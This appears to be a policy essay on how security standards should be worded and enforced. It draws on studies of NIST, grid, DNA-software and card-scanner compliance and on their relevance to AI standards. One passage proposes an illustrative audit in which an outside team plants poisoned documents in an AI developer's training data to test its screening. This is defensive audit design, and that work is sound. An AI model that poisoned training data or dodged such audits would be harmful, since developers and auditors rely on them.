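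There is better evidence that rules go out of date. *Measuring NIST Authentication Standards Compliance by Higher Education Institutions* (Apthorpe, Beavers and colleagues, 2024) compared the login policies of 135 American and Canadian colleges with NIST's current guidelines. Many colleges still made people change their passwords regularly and include particular kinds of character. NIST had dropped these rules, contrary to Herley's argument that security advice can only accumulate, but many colleges kept enforcing them.

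Strict enforcement can also discourage companies from looking for violations and reporting them. Grid companies face fines of up to $1 million a day, even for violations they report themselves. The grid expert in the study by Stevens and colleagues said this encourages companies to do the minimum, because looking harder may reveal a violation they have to pay for. ETSI's duty to disclose unresolved threats creates a similar incentive. The grid expert would end fines for self-reported violations, which seems sensible as long as the company then fixes them.

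Specific rules do, however, make enforcement possible. The grid regulator fined Duke Energy $10 million for 127 infractions, which would have been much harder if the rules had only required the company to be "resilient". A broad standard can even protect a careless company. *NIST's Software Un-Standards* (Choi, 2025) describes an Ohio law that protects businesses from liability for data breaches if they implement appropriate controls, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. If a customer sues after a breach, the court may have to decide what "appropriate" means before deciding whether the protection applies.

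Overall, the evidence favours specific rules, provided that somebody keeps them up to date. Outdated or counterproductive rules should be revised quickly rather than made vaguer, because vaguer wording would bring back the problems that account for two thirds of the concerns in the table of US standards. Whether revision happens depends on the standards body. The card industry has since extended its standard to a company's whole network, closing a gap that Stevens and colleagues had identified, but when the researchers contacted the tax agency nine times in three months, they got only automated replies. Revision does less to reduce wasted effort, since documenting compliance takes time even when a rule is up to date.

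### A goal with evidence attached

A compromise is to state a broad goal and require specific evidence for it. Jin and colleagues recommend something close to this for the DNA standard. Each laboratory would have to state which kinds of sample it intends to analyse and what performance it would accept, precisely enough that the results could prove it wrong. The standard would not impose one error rate on every laboratory.

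Under the new rule, all five audits would have failed until the laboratories added an intended range of samples, which none of the audits stated. The Maryland laboratory reported that the software wrongly excluded true contributors in up to 16% of cases and concluded that it had performed "as expected", without having said what it expected. The rule would have required it to write down a limit first. It could still have chosen 20% and passed, but a defence lawyer or prosecutor could then have asked why 20% was acceptable, which is much easier than arguing about the meaning of "address".

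The required evidence has to concern the requirement's goal. The British AI toolkit advises organisations to consult their data protection officer about whether their use of data is lawful. Madhavan and colleagues first considered this unenforceable, but changed their minds after their experts pointed out that an organisation could document the consultation. An auditor could check for that document, but the organisation could still have ignored the officer's advice. The goal of lawful processing would therefore need its own evidence, such as a record of what the organisation changed in response to the advice.

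For AI security, a requirement on data poisoning might look like this (the numbers are invented):

1. **Goal:** the developer shall protect its training data against poisoning.
2. Before each major training run, the developer shall give the auditor a list of the data's sources and of everyone who could change the data.
3. An outside team shall slip 200 poisoned documents into the incoming data by routes that a real attacker could use. It shall keep a secret list so that the developer can remove them before training.
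4. The developer passes if its screening catches at least 190 and wrongly rejects no more than 1% of ordinary documents.
5. The developer shall report every run of this test, including failures.

An auditor could reach a verdict on steps 2 to 5, and the goal would still apply to attacks that the test doesn't cover. As with card scanners, the outside team and its methods should change between tests so that developers can't tune their screening to them. The auditor would also have to apply the pass mark, because four of the six scanning services didn't apply theirs.

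None of these studies directly tested this compromise. The case for it rests on what the failed standards lacked. A standards body could test it by giving two groups of auditors the same flawed systems and counting how many flaws each group let through. One group would get only the goal, and the other would get the goal and the evidence rules.

### How much of this applies to AI?

The findings about wording apply best to AI standards, because "significant", "sufficient" and "appropriate" cause the same problems in any technology. The section of the tax standard with the most concerns was copied from old versions of NIST's SP 800-53, which NIST had since updated twice. NIST's planned AI overlays and the SL5 standard also build on SP 800-53. If they don't incorporate NIST's later changes, AI companies could also end up with outdated rules.

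The scanner study probably understates the difficulty for AI. The scanners check for known flaws, which the system's owner can usually fix once they are found. A tester of an AI agent has no complete list of attacks to work from, and the developer may be unable to fix what the tester finds. But there are few developers of leading AI models, and outside experts watch them closely, so they might get more careful checks than a small online shop.

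The error rate of DNA software, like that of an AI model, depends on the input and the user. But a laboratory can expect future samples to resemble past ones, whereas someone attacking an AI model chooses the inputs. So although the DNA study is good evidence of how organisations respond to vague requirements, it is poor evidence of how well passing a test predicts resistance to attack.

Similar insurance figures may be hard to get for AI. Cyber Essentials covers common attacks that affect many ordinary businesses, so insurers see enough claims to compare certified businesses with others. Only a few companies hold valuable model weights, and a theft may go unnoticed for years. Claims for prompt injection against AI agents would be easier to compare, because many businesses use agents and some attacks cause losses that they will notice. EN 304 223 is only about a year old, so insurers have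 had little time to see whether companies that follow it make fewer claims. They could start collecting the data now by asking each policyholder which provisions an outsider has tested, and by recording how the attacker got in whenever a policyholder makes a claim.
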